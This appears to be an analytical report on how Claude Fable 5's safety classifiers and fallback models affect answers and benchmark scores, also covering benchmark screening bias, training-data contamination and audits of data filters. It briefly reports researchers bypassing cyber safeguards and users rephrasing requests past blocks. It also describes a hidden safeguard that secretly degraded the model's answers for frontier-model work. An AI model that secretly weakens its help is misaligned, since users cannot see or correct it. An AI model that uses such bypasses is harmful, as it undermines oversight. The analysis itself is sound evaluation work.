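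The July 1 change followed a suspension of nearly three weeks. The US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning that outside researchers had bypassed its cyber safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, but doesn't say how many more.

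The August change went in the opposite direction. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company when it rewrote the biology classifier's rules, and it described harmless uses in more detail. It may also have had real mistakes to learn from, since it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which it says is partly to identify false positives.

The retrained classifier lets through far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and more clinical questions from healthcare professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

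The 85% reduction is also an average. If nearly every biology request fell back at launch and people kept asking the same mix of questions, roughly one in seven would still fall back after the update. Those requests would come mostly from specialists, so a virologist might notice little difference even if a patient asking about a blood test never saw another fallback.

The update also reached customers at different times. According to Anthropic's help page, it took effect on August 6 in the company's own apps and platform, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services were to follow. Before the update reached those services, two people could send the same biology question to "Claude Fable 5" and get answers from different models.

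Every change in the table concerns a filter or a fallback rather than Fable 5 itself. Anyone repeating a June test in September would need to know the original test's date and platform as well as the model's name. It also helps to record which model answered, which UK AISI's testing software does for each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks* page.

Upgrading to a newer model can have a similar effect. Opus 5 doesn't fall back to another model on biology questions. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A toxicologist who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore find that Opus 5 still answers many of their questions.

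### What the main model has read when a classifier fires

The system cards for Fable 5 and Opus 5 describe the same two-stage screening for cybersecurity. A probe on the main model's activations passes suspicious traffic to a second model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

A separate classifier could screen a request before the main model processes it, but a probe on the main model's activations can flag the request only after the model has processed at least part of the input.

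Anthropic's documentation for programmers includes a sample record in which Fable 5 declines a request after 535 input tokens and 0 output tokens, and Opus 4.8 then answers it. In some categories, Anthropic charges for such a refusal at the rates of "the model that ran it", even though that model wrote nothing the user could see.

Classifiers can also fire after the main model has started to answer. If the programmer has set up a fallback model and the answer is streaming to the screen, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so two models may write one answer. If the answer isn't streaming, the system discards the partial text and the fallback model starts from the beginning.

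In long tasks, the main model may do a lot of work before a classifier stops it. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber safeguards on 410 attempts to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. An agent could therefore run commands and change files before the system falls back to a weaker model, which would have to take over a half-finished job. Every task was offensive, so the test doesn't measure how often the safeguards would stop harmless work.

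The probe therefore filters Fable 5's answers rather than its input. The screening system is fully an upstream filter for Opus, the fallback model, because it determines which of Fable 5's requests Opus receives. It also acts as an upstream filter for Fable 5 when the API has recorded an earlier fallback and sends the next turn directly to Opus.

This conclusion is best supported for cybersecurity, the area where the system cards describe the probe. Anthropic describes the biology classifiers only as smaller AI systems that detect restricted requests or harmful outputs. Some of these classifiers may screen the text before the main model reads it.

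Because the checks also cover search results, what a retriever finds can trigger a classifier. Suppose a user asks how to clean an accordion that has been in a damp cellar, and the retriever adds a page about the toxins in mould. The page could trigger a biology fallback even if the question alone wouldn't. The user would see that the model had switched, but might not guess that a search result caused it. Editing the question might not help if the retriever kept finding the same page.

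### The undisclosed safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers instead of sending requests to another model. It applied when a user asked for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces the original system card's list of methods Anthropic could use: altering the prompt, steering the model's activations, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

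The 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the average understates the effect on them. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users and sent 1% of all traffic, the share would have been about 3%.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that enforcing the rule technically would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

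Goldman collected the objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, increasing the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the safeguard would hamper people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's.

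Some of these objections were to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Anthropic gave way on the secrecy by the day after launch, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and on June 11 it rewrote the system card to describe the visible fallback. But it kept the restriction. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but thought the company should drop this category of refusals entirely.

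The same post quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly "with very few false positives". This reasoning is plausible, because a user who sees a block can rephrase the request until it gets through, so the developer has to block similar harmless requests too. A company spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers.

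But this argument is only about the number of false positives, and each one probably does more harm when it is hidden. A student whose harmless question triggered the hidden safeguard might rely on the weakened answer, but if a fallback notice appeared, the student could rephrase the question or use another model. Hidden errors are also harder to correct because users don't complain about a block they can't see, so Anthropic would have had to find the errors in its own records.

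The visible safeguard may have caused few false positives. By September, Anthropic listed frontier model development, along with biology, among the categories where it measured low volumes of false positives. It now charges for refusals in these categories, even those that come before any output, to discourage people from repeatedly testing the safeguards. The low volume is weak evidence of accuracy because few people ask about building frontier models.

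## How request filters and question filters change benchmark scores

When Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers flag an exam question, the system returns either a refusal or an answer from a weaker fallback model, and the tester has to decide how to score it. Let *f* be the share of questions the classifiers divert, *a* the main model's accuracy on the questions it answers itself, and *b* the fallback model's accuracy on the diverted ones. Testers have used three scoring rules.

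| Score | Treatment of a diverted question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | Mark the fallback model's answer | (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb* |
| Strict | Count it as a failure | (1 − *f*)*a* |
| Answered-only | Leave it out | *a* |

The blended score minus the strict score is *fb*. Since *b* can't exceed 1, the share of diverted questions, *f*, must be at least as large as that difference. Anyone who has both scores can therefore calculate a minimum for *f*, even if the tester never published it.

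### GPQA Diamond under each rule

Fable 5 scored 93.18% (blended) and 55.56% (strict) in Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The 37.62-point difference comes from questions that the classifiers diverted and the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered correctly, so the classifiers diverted at least 37.6% of the questions. They diverted at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered the 55.56% it got right. Opus 4.8 therefore got at least about 85% of the diverted questions right.

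If it got 90% right, the classifiers diverted about 42% of the questions and Fable 5 scored about 95% on the rest.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked second on the blended score and 94th on the strict score. The blended score describes what people get in Anthropic's apps and the strict score describes what programmers get if they haven't set up a fallback, but neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows.

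The questions that got past the classifiers aren't a random sample, so the 95% may not reflect how the model would score on the full test. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. GPQA covers biology, chemistry and physics, so physics probably makes up a larger share of the remaining questions than of the full test.

Suppose a test has 60 physics and 40 chemistry questions. Model X gets 97% of the physics and 85% of the chemistry right, and model Y gets 96% and 93%. On the full test, Y scores 94.8% and X scores 92.2%. If a filter diverts all of X's chemistry questions and X is scored only on the questions it answers, X gets 97% and appears to beat Y by 2.2 points. Scoring Y on the same 60 questions cuts X's lead to 1 point, but doesn't show which model is better at chemistry.

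To measure the filter's effect, a tester needs the main model's accuracy, *a*\*, on the diverted questions with the filter switched off. The filter lowers the blended score by *f*(*a*\* − *b*). Anthropic's own tests gave a score of 94% on GPQA Diamond, thezvi reports. If that is the unfiltered model's score, diverting around 40% of the questions lowered Fable 5's score by less than 1 point, which is within the blended score's standard error of 1.94 points. The test is so easy for current models that the score hardly depends on which one answers.

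### When the diverted share is known

GPQA gives only a range for *f*. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), on the successor model released that September, lists the number of diverted tasks for two benchmarks, so the algebra gives exact values. The benchmarks are Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line environment, and SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The last two columns follow from the published scores and counts.

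| Benchmark | Diverted | Blended | Strict | Answered-only | Passed among diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% | 16 of 23 |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% | 32 of 195 |

On SRE Bench, the three rules give scores of 11%, 23% and 42%. The 42% comes from only 67 tasks, so its standard error is about 6 points, and those tasks may be easier than the ones the classifiers stopped. Running the fallback model on all 262 tasks would help to test whether they are. If it also did much better on the 67 than on the rest, they are probably easier.

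The "passed among diverted" figures don't measure the fallback model alone, because in a long task Fable 5.1 may have done the early steps before a classifier fired. Vals AI calls the diverted tasks "fallback-assisted".

This effect is much smaller in averages over many benchmarks. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the firm's overall measure, from 75.14% to 74.92%, and Fable 5.1's from 67.87% to 66.85%. The classifiers also affected tests that have little to do with biology or hacking. Scores fell from 55.29% to 54.33% on Legal Research Bench and from 6.67% to 5.83% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark.

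Vals AI appears to use both scoring rules in the same list of results, with a strict score of 5.83% for Harvey's benchmark and a blended score of 22.90% for SRE Bench. Vals AI's *Methodology* explains how the firm calculates standard errors but gives no rule for fallbacks or refusals. Switching between blended and strict scoring changes the SRE Bench result by 12.2 points, compared with a standard error of 2.6 points.

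### Fallback rates at Artificial Analysis

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported only blended scores for Fable 5, but it published the fallback rates. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, in the Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. The rate was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, and AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination. It was only 2% on GDPval-AA, which tests office work.

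These rates limit how much of a score gap the filter can explain. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam at Artificial Analysis, so its strict score must be at least 44%. Anthropic reports 59.0% without tools for Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. For the filter to account for the whole 6-point gap, Mythos 5 would have to beat Opus 4.8 by 67 points on the diverted questions. Its average lead in Anthropic's tests was 9 points, so the filter would account for less than 1 point of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in how Artificial Analysis and Anthropic ran the exam, since Opus 4.8 also scored about 4 points lower at Artificial Analysis.

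A blended score also understates the main model's lead over its fallback, because the fallback model's answers to the diverted tasks count toward both scores. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the index, 3.5 points above Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* puts the gain at 5.7%. At a fallback rate of 8%, blending probably has only a small effect on that lead.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis switched from counting tasks to counting output tokens, and reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of them across the index. Long coding and office tasks produce far more tokens than science questions, so a filter that diverts mostly science questions affects a smaller share of tokens than of tasks. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the classifiers fired half as often. The index scores aren't directly comparable either. Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial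 Analysis listed Fable 5 at 62, so comparing it with Fable 5's earlier score of 64.9 understates the gap.

### A discrepancy in Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long professional tasks, such as producing a financial workbook or a 3D model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5 a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks it finished alone, 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that Opus 4.8 took over about 15% of the tasks. But the article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which would give an overall rate of 21.0%.

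*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) confirms the 22.0% in its main results but doesn't list refusals there. The public test has 152 distinct tasks, and the percentages fit well if Fable 5 did 101 of them alone and 51 with help. If it passed 23 of the 101 and 9 of the 51, the pass rates are 22.8% and 17.6%, and the share diverted is 34%. The article's comparison figures also match whole numbers of passes out of 101, with 24 for GPT-5.5 (23.8%) and 16 for Opus 4.8 (15.8%).

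On this reading, the overall rate should be 32 of 152, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% may include repeated runs. Fable 5 passed 20.9% of the 55 tasks in the middle of the benchmark's three difficulty tiers. That is 11.5 passes, and a half pass is possible only if the evaluators ran some tasks more than once. So the 35% is probably right, and the overall rate and the split probably come from different sets of runs. This reconstruction relies on rounded percentages, and only the evaluators could confirm it.

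It would also mean that Fable 5 was only one task behind GPT-5.5 on the tasks it finished alone. Both have since fallen well behind the leaders, which Snorkel AI lists as Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%.

### The same model with and without the filter

Anthropic could run the model with and without the filter, and its Terminal-Bench 2.1 results come close to directly measuring how much the filter lowers the score. Mythos 5, which ran without the filter, scored 88.0%. Fable 5, the filtered version, scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its trials switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own.

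If the diverted trials had been typical, the filter should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points, which is 20.9% of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The actual drop was 3.7 points. Perhaps the classifiers diverted the tasks on which the stronger model has its biggest advantage, or perhaps Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over a partly finished task. Chance could also explain the larger drop, since with 445 trials per model, the standard error of the difference between two scores is roughly 2 points.

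The two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, score nearly the same on tests where the classifiers rarely fire. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. By contrast, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version. A blended score for "Fable 5" on that test would therefore be a score for Opus 4.8.

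### What changes the diverted share

The share of diverted questions can change with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, even when the model and benchmark stay the same. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports 10,552 runs on biology tasks. On one benchmark, SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 49.3% in another harness, Pi. For Claude Opus 5, the pattern was mostly reversed, with more refusals in Claude Code. A score based only on answered questions therefore also depends on the harness, because the harness affects which questions remain.

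LatchBio also found that refusals clustered by subject. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about how pathogens evade immunity or drugs, but never refused tasks about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish. It answered 7 of 100 tasks on the TxBench-PP benchmark. LatchBio considered a numerical comparison with Opus 5 very difficult because those tasks were so few and so different.

Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. They typically followed about 1,900 output tokens and four commands, and in 40% of these runs the model had opened a file in a format that often holds gene-expression data. The instructions alone had passed the classifiers, so a tester couldn't have predicted these refusals by screening the questions.

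Retuning a classifier can change a benchmark score even if the model stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares results from before and after the July re-release, which added a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Fable 5 fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on the part of Mercor's APEX-SWE benchmark that involves debugging from production records, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on the part that involves connecting software systems. A weakness in the model is unlikely to have caused the larger drop, although Mercor comments that the new release seems to struggle with diagnosis. The new classifier flags more harmless debugging requests, and Fable 5's score on Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark barely moved, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

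Some testers apply a scoring rule by accident. In MemClaw's *PeerRank · Run “Mondial”* (2026), 4 of Fable 5's 80 answers were empty, although the API had logged the requests as successful. The judges gave each blank about 1 out of 10, which is almost strict scoring. Without the blanks, the model would have averaged about 8.8 and ranked first.

The software company Tessl excluded refused tasks from its scores and disclosed the effect. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and the older Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Fable 5 refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 completed. If those refusals counted as zero, Fable 5's average would drop to 90.3, below Opus 4.8's unless Opus 4.8 did very badly on those 26 tasks.

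### Tests built from questions that models fail

Models can also filter a benchmark's questions before the benchmark is used. Humanity's Last Exam tried each submitted question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models did badly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts passed this filter. The filter made sense because the best models were scoring so highly on older tests such as MMLU that the results no longer separated them.

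A hypothetical example can show two side effects of this kind of screening. Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions, and the marking key has the wrong answer for 5% of them. The screening model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and happens to match the wrong key on 10% of the flawed ones. The organisers keep every question where the model's answer doesn't match the key.

| | Sound questions | Wrong answer key | Share with wrong key |
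|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Kept | 1,900 | 450 | 19% |

The filter keeps 20% of the sound questions and 90% of the flawed ones, so the share of flawed questions nearly quadruples. A better screening model would raise that share further. One that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly would leave 475 sound questions and 450 flawed ones.

The screening model is also at a disadvantage on the finished test, where it scores 0% if it repeats its earlier answers. An equally good model whose mistakes are unrelated would score 67%. Real models share many mistakes, so the gap should be smaller in practice, and it should be largest for the models least like the screening model.

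In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered existing language tests with 18 models. Stronger screening models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models could change with the choice of screening model. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on.

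The clearest evidence of how screening affected Humanity's Last Exam is its share of wrong answers. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Screening may not be the only cause, because reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. But the estimate is in line with what arithmetic predicts when this kind of filter is applied to questions with a modest error rate. Fable 5's classifiers divert questions in the same two subjects, so a score that counts only the questions it answered would also leave out many of the disputed ones.

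The disadvantage to the models used for screening is harder to measure. When the exam came out in early 2025, the best score was about 8%, and Fable 5 reached 53% in June 2026. Some of that rise must come from the low starting point, because the organisers had selected questions that models of the time got wrong. Working out how much would require the rejected questions and the newer models' scores on them.

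Agents' Last Exam relies more on human checks. Engineers try out each task, and a committee of experts then verifies the reference answer and checks that the grading isn't impossibly narrow. The benchmark still has a top tier of 38 tasks on which most agents score 0%. If the evaluators chose these tasks partly by how agents scored, any task with a faulty grader would have ended up there too. A few configurations passed one of the 38, so at least some of the tier is solvable.

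### Quality filters and leaked test questions

Quality filters on training data can make a test easier, whereas screening makes it harder for some models. Copies of benchmark questions circulate on the web, often with answers. A model that trains on them may remember the answers, a problem known as contamination. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tested whether quality classifiers favour pages that contain these questions.

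The Gaperon team hid 35 test questions among 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen were from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA, and each was a separate document that included the solution. Four quality classifiers then scored all 100,000 documents. The DataComp-LM classifier, trained on instructions and Reddit explanations, put all 25 of the MMLU and GSM8K questions in its top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked them high. The Gaperon team's own classifier, trained on grades for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, didn't noticeably favour test questions.

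If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and every leaked question is among them, the leaked questions' share of the data grows 20-fold. DataComp-LM's developers kept the top 10%, so their factor would be 10. The filter removes nine-tenths of the other text without adding copies of the questions, so training on a fixed number of tokens includes each leaked question about ten times as often.

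The experiment used only 35 neatly formatted documents. On the real web, a leaked question may be buried in a long page with advertisements and comments, and the page could score much lower. But such leaks still get through. Godey and colleagues found that the DataComp-LM dataset contains an educational website with a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, including answers and explanations.

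They also searched the training data of two generations of an open model and found 1% of MMLU's questions word for word in the data for OLMo-1 and 24% in the data for OLMo-2, which included the DataComp-LM dataset. The filter would be expected to produce such an increase, but the two training sets also differ in other ways. Some matches are meaningless, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere.

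It's less clear that the leaks raised scores. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the others. But six models from other developers also scored higher on those questions, by 5.5 points on average. Those models may have been trained on the same leaks from elsewhere on the web, or the questions may just be easier. And the DataComp-LM model's score didn't fall when its developers removed such overlaps from its training data.

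The evidence is a little stronger for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage and draws partly on the advice site WikiHow. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 4.3 points higher on WikiHow questions with exact matches in its training data than on WikiHow questions overall. For the other models tested, the difference was between 0.5 and 2.6 points.

Godey and colleagues tested how much contamination could raise scores by training some of their models further on benchmark test sets, which made up as much as 75% of the data in one mix. The models' scores became competitive, even on some benchmarks left out of this final stage, but were only modestly higher than those of comparable open models. Test data that leaks in by accident makes up a much smaller share of the training data, so it probably raises scores much less.

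Developers have little reason to look for leaked benchmark questions in their training data. The Gaperon team filtered for good writing rather than educational content, and a language model judge tended to prefer their models' text, but the models lagged on benchmarks. The team also decided not to remove leaked questions, partly because it would be comparing its models with others whose developers hadn't removed them thoroughly. A developer who picks the filter with the best benchmark scores may unintentionally pick the one that lets through the most leaked questions.

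Leaks of test questions into training data can be hard to notice during training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that GPQA got into the training data for a model called Soofi S. A rule meant to select only training material relied on file labels, and GPQA's test questions were labelled "train". The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout that stage of training and saw no sudden jumps. They learned of the mistake only after outsiders inspected the data, which would have been impossible with a private training set.

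Keeping the test secret is a more reliable protection. Sun and colleagues released only about 10% of their tasks and plan to replace them over time. But secrecy conflicts with Anthropic's request screening, because the company keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

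## How to detect what a filter removes

How well anyone can check a filter depends on how much of the system they can see. The operator can compare what entered the filter with what passed. A researcher with a copy of the filter can test it on chosen inputs, while an outsider usually sees only the main model's answers.

### Reading a sample of the rejects

An operator can start with a reject log, which records each item the filter removed, its score and the reason for removal. Reviewers then read a random sample of the log to estimate how often the filter removes something useful. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the log. Suppose the log holds 1,000,000 documents, and reviewers read 400 and find 30 useful ones. The estimated error rate is 7.5%, with a standard error of √(0.075 × 0.925 / 400), or 1.3 percentage points. That gives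 a 95% interval of about 4.9% to 10.1%, or between 49,000 and 101,000 useful documents removed.

If none of the 400 sampled documents is useful, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.75%. The log could still contain as many as about 7,500 useful documents.

*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of climate research, describes an audit of a language model that had screened papers for relevance and rated its confidence in each rejection. The reviewers sampled 150 of the 2,343 rejected records, choosing less certain rejections at a higher rate. Nine records seemed worth a closer look. None proved relevant on a full reading, but the reviewers thought nine was enough to justify checking every remaining medium-confidence rejection. The audit eventually added 12 papers to the collection.

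Reviews can also reveal that a rule is badly written. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark made of synthetic library documents, had a check for documents that gave away their own catalogue labels. The first version flagged 15 to 20% of documents, most of them wrongly, because it matched labels even in ordinary phrases. The developers narrowed the check to places such as headings, and it then flagged 2.48% of an earlier corpus and less than 0.5% of a newer one. A narrower rule may miss real cases, so reviewers should also sample the documents that pass.

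Language models could do some of the reading, but people need to check their judgements. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied text and code that activists generate to spoil AI training data. Human annotators found defects in 68.0% of 322 documents. Three of the six language models gave overall rates within the humans' margin of error, but flagged different documents. An operator who used such a model could get an accurate error rate from the wrong list of errors. Having people recheck a random sample of the model's work would reveal this.

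Some tools already support logging. NVIDIA's documentation page *Classifier and Heuristic Quality Filtering* describes an optional setting that stores a filter's score with each document, though a reject log also needs the documents that failed. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a dataset covering 1,868 combinations of language and script, and its developers released the version from before filtering. Outsiders can also sample the rejects themselves, because the public listing for Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* includes removed documents, such as those in the folder "acm_Arab_removed" for Mesopotamian Arabic.

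Operators can't always publish or even store rejects, because some images are illegal to possess and a log from a bioweapons filter would gather the most dangerous documents in one place. They can instead store each item's address, score, reason for rejection and hash (a short code computed from the content that can identify an exact copy). Reviewers can then read the rejects least likely to be dangerous. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter removed every document that its keyword rule flagged. An operator could run a classifier on such rejects and have people read only those it labels harmless. This would find many false positives, but it would miss harmless documents that the classifier also flags.

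### Small groups and uncertain labels

A simple random sample of rejects usually misses rare material unless it is very large. If guides to repairing accordions make up one reject in 10,000, a log of a million rejects contains 100 of them. A sample of 400 has a 96% chance of including none, even if the filter wrongly rejected all 100. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

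Sampling within the group solves this. Reviewers could search the log for "accordion" and read 50 of the 100 guides. If 30 are useful, the estimated error rate for the group is 60%, with an interval of roughly 50% to 70%. At that rate, the group contains about 60 useful guides, which are less than 0.1% of the 75,000 useful documents in the whole log and too few to notice in the overall rate.

Operators can sample rejects by rule. In the pipeline that *Olmo 3* describes, the address blocklist made only about 1% of the removals, so a random sample of 400 rejects would include about four that the blocklist removed. It would be better to review the same number of rejects from each rule, then weight each rule's error rate by how many documents it removed.

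If the operator has labels for the whole pool, comparing retention rates between groups is quicker than reading the documents. The precision of the comparison depends mostly on how many items from the smaller group survive. Suppose a filter keeps 8% of 100,000 documents from one group and 4% of 1,000 from another, a retention ratio of 0.5. With 40 survivors in the smaller group, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.37 to 0.68. If the smaller group had 100 documents and 4 survivors, the interval would be 0.19 to 1.31, which is compatible with no difference.

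*FineWeb2* grouped web pages by how many near-copies each had and calculated the share of each group that its filters removed. In French, removal rates were above average for pages that appeared only once and for those with the most copies. *FineWeb2* then repeated pages from the groups with the lowest removal rates up to ten times in the training data.

Counting copies is easy, but labels for dialect or identity usually come from another classifier, which makes its own errors. Suppose one document in 10,000 is in a certain dialect, and a classifier detects 90% of those documents but also wrongly labels 1% of all others. In a pool of a million documents, it would label about 90 correctly and 10,000 wrongly. The retention rate for "dialect" documents would then almost entirely reflect other text. The African American Language labels that Deas and colleagues checked were far more accurate than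 this, but most were still wrong.

One substitute is to use the classifier only to make a shortlist and have native speakers confirm the labels. Another is to use what people say about themselves, as Lucy and colleagues did with "about" pages. They also checked 200 of those pages by hand to estimate how often the location labels were wrong.

Operators can also pass documents of a known kind through the filters, which avoids labelling the pool. Zhang and colleagues did this with 2,000 pieces of real technical documentation from seven open-source projects. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of them, compared with 33.2% of ordinary crawled pages that had passed language identification. Most of the loss came from a rule that requires most words on a page to contain a letter, which text full of numbers and symbols can fail. The seven projects may not be typical, but a gap this large is worth investigating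 in any pipeline.

### A classifier for the pool and what passed

Comparing groups finds only the gaps that someone thought to look for. To search more widely, an operator can train a small model to tell documents in the unfiltered pool from those that passed the filter, using equal numbers of each. If the model succeeds on new documents, the operator reads the ones it classifies with the most confidence and tests which features it relies on.

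The model's scores also estimate retention rates. If a perfect classifier gives document type *x* a probability *s* of coming from the filtered set, the selection formula implies

*k*(*x*) / E[*k*] = *s* / (1 − *s*)

Suppose a filter keeps 10% of the pool and the classifier gives recipes a score of 0.2. The filter then keeps recipes at a quarter of the average rate, or 2.5%.

Accuracy is harder to interpret, because the pool also contains everything that passed. For a hard cutoff that keeps a fraction *r* of the pool, even the best possible classifier is right only 1 − *r*/2 of the time. That limit is 95% for a filter that keeps a tenth of the pool and 55% for one that keeps nine-tenths, although the second filter might have removed every page in some dialect. An operator with a reject log can avoid this problem by training the classifier to tell kept documents from rejected ones.

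The closest large test compared filtered datasets with one another rather than with the unfiltered pools they came from. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter model to tell apart C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which all come from Common Crawl and went through similar filtering. The model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%. Someone reading samples would therefore have missed much of the difference.

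Mansour and Heckel then altered the text to find out what the classifier was using. They retrained and retested it on each altered version.

| Text from C4 and FineWeb | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Reworded sentence by sentence, format kept | 83.2% |
| Reworded freely | 79.5% |
| Reworded with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Original words, formatting stripped out | 72.4% |

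Formatting mattered a lot, but the classifier still did much better than chance without it, so the datasets also differ in vocabulary and content.

Some of these differences have nothing to do with filtering. The software that extracted text for the DataComp-LM dataset often put blank lines between sentences, so a classifier could recognise that dataset without learning anything about which pages its filters removed. An operator can avoid this by drawing both samples from text extracted with the same software.

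### Training with and without the filter

Examining the documents alone can't show whether the removed text would have improved the main model. To measure that, developers have to train models on data that differ only in whether the filter ran. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a small language model, reports detailed counts of rejected documents by reason. Its filters kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 candidate records. But the developers didn't train a matching model without the filters, so the paper doesn't claim that any filter improved the model.

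Large open projects train such controls. Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules this way when they built FineWeb. The single rule that helped most on HellaSwag removes text that doesn't end in punctuation, but they left it out because it removed too much text. They wrote new rules that gave better results and removed less. The *FineWeb2* developers trained 207 models on 29 billion tokens each to choose filter thresholds, and compared them with an unfiltered baseline.

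Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well small models predict the results of larger ones. They trained 1,050 models across 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. That is useful for choosing between very different datasets, but about one decision in five would be wrong.

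Random variation makes small effects hard to detect. For some datasets, scores on most tasks varied between otherwise identical 1-billion-parameter runs with a standard deviation as high as 2 points. The difference between two such runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Averaging three runs on each side reduces this to 1.6, which is still too large to detect a 1-point effect reliably. A 95% interval of plus or minus 1 point would require about 31 runs on each side.

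The training settings can also change which dataset performs better. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the DataComp-LM dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. The original did better at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but a slightly higher rate reversed the result.

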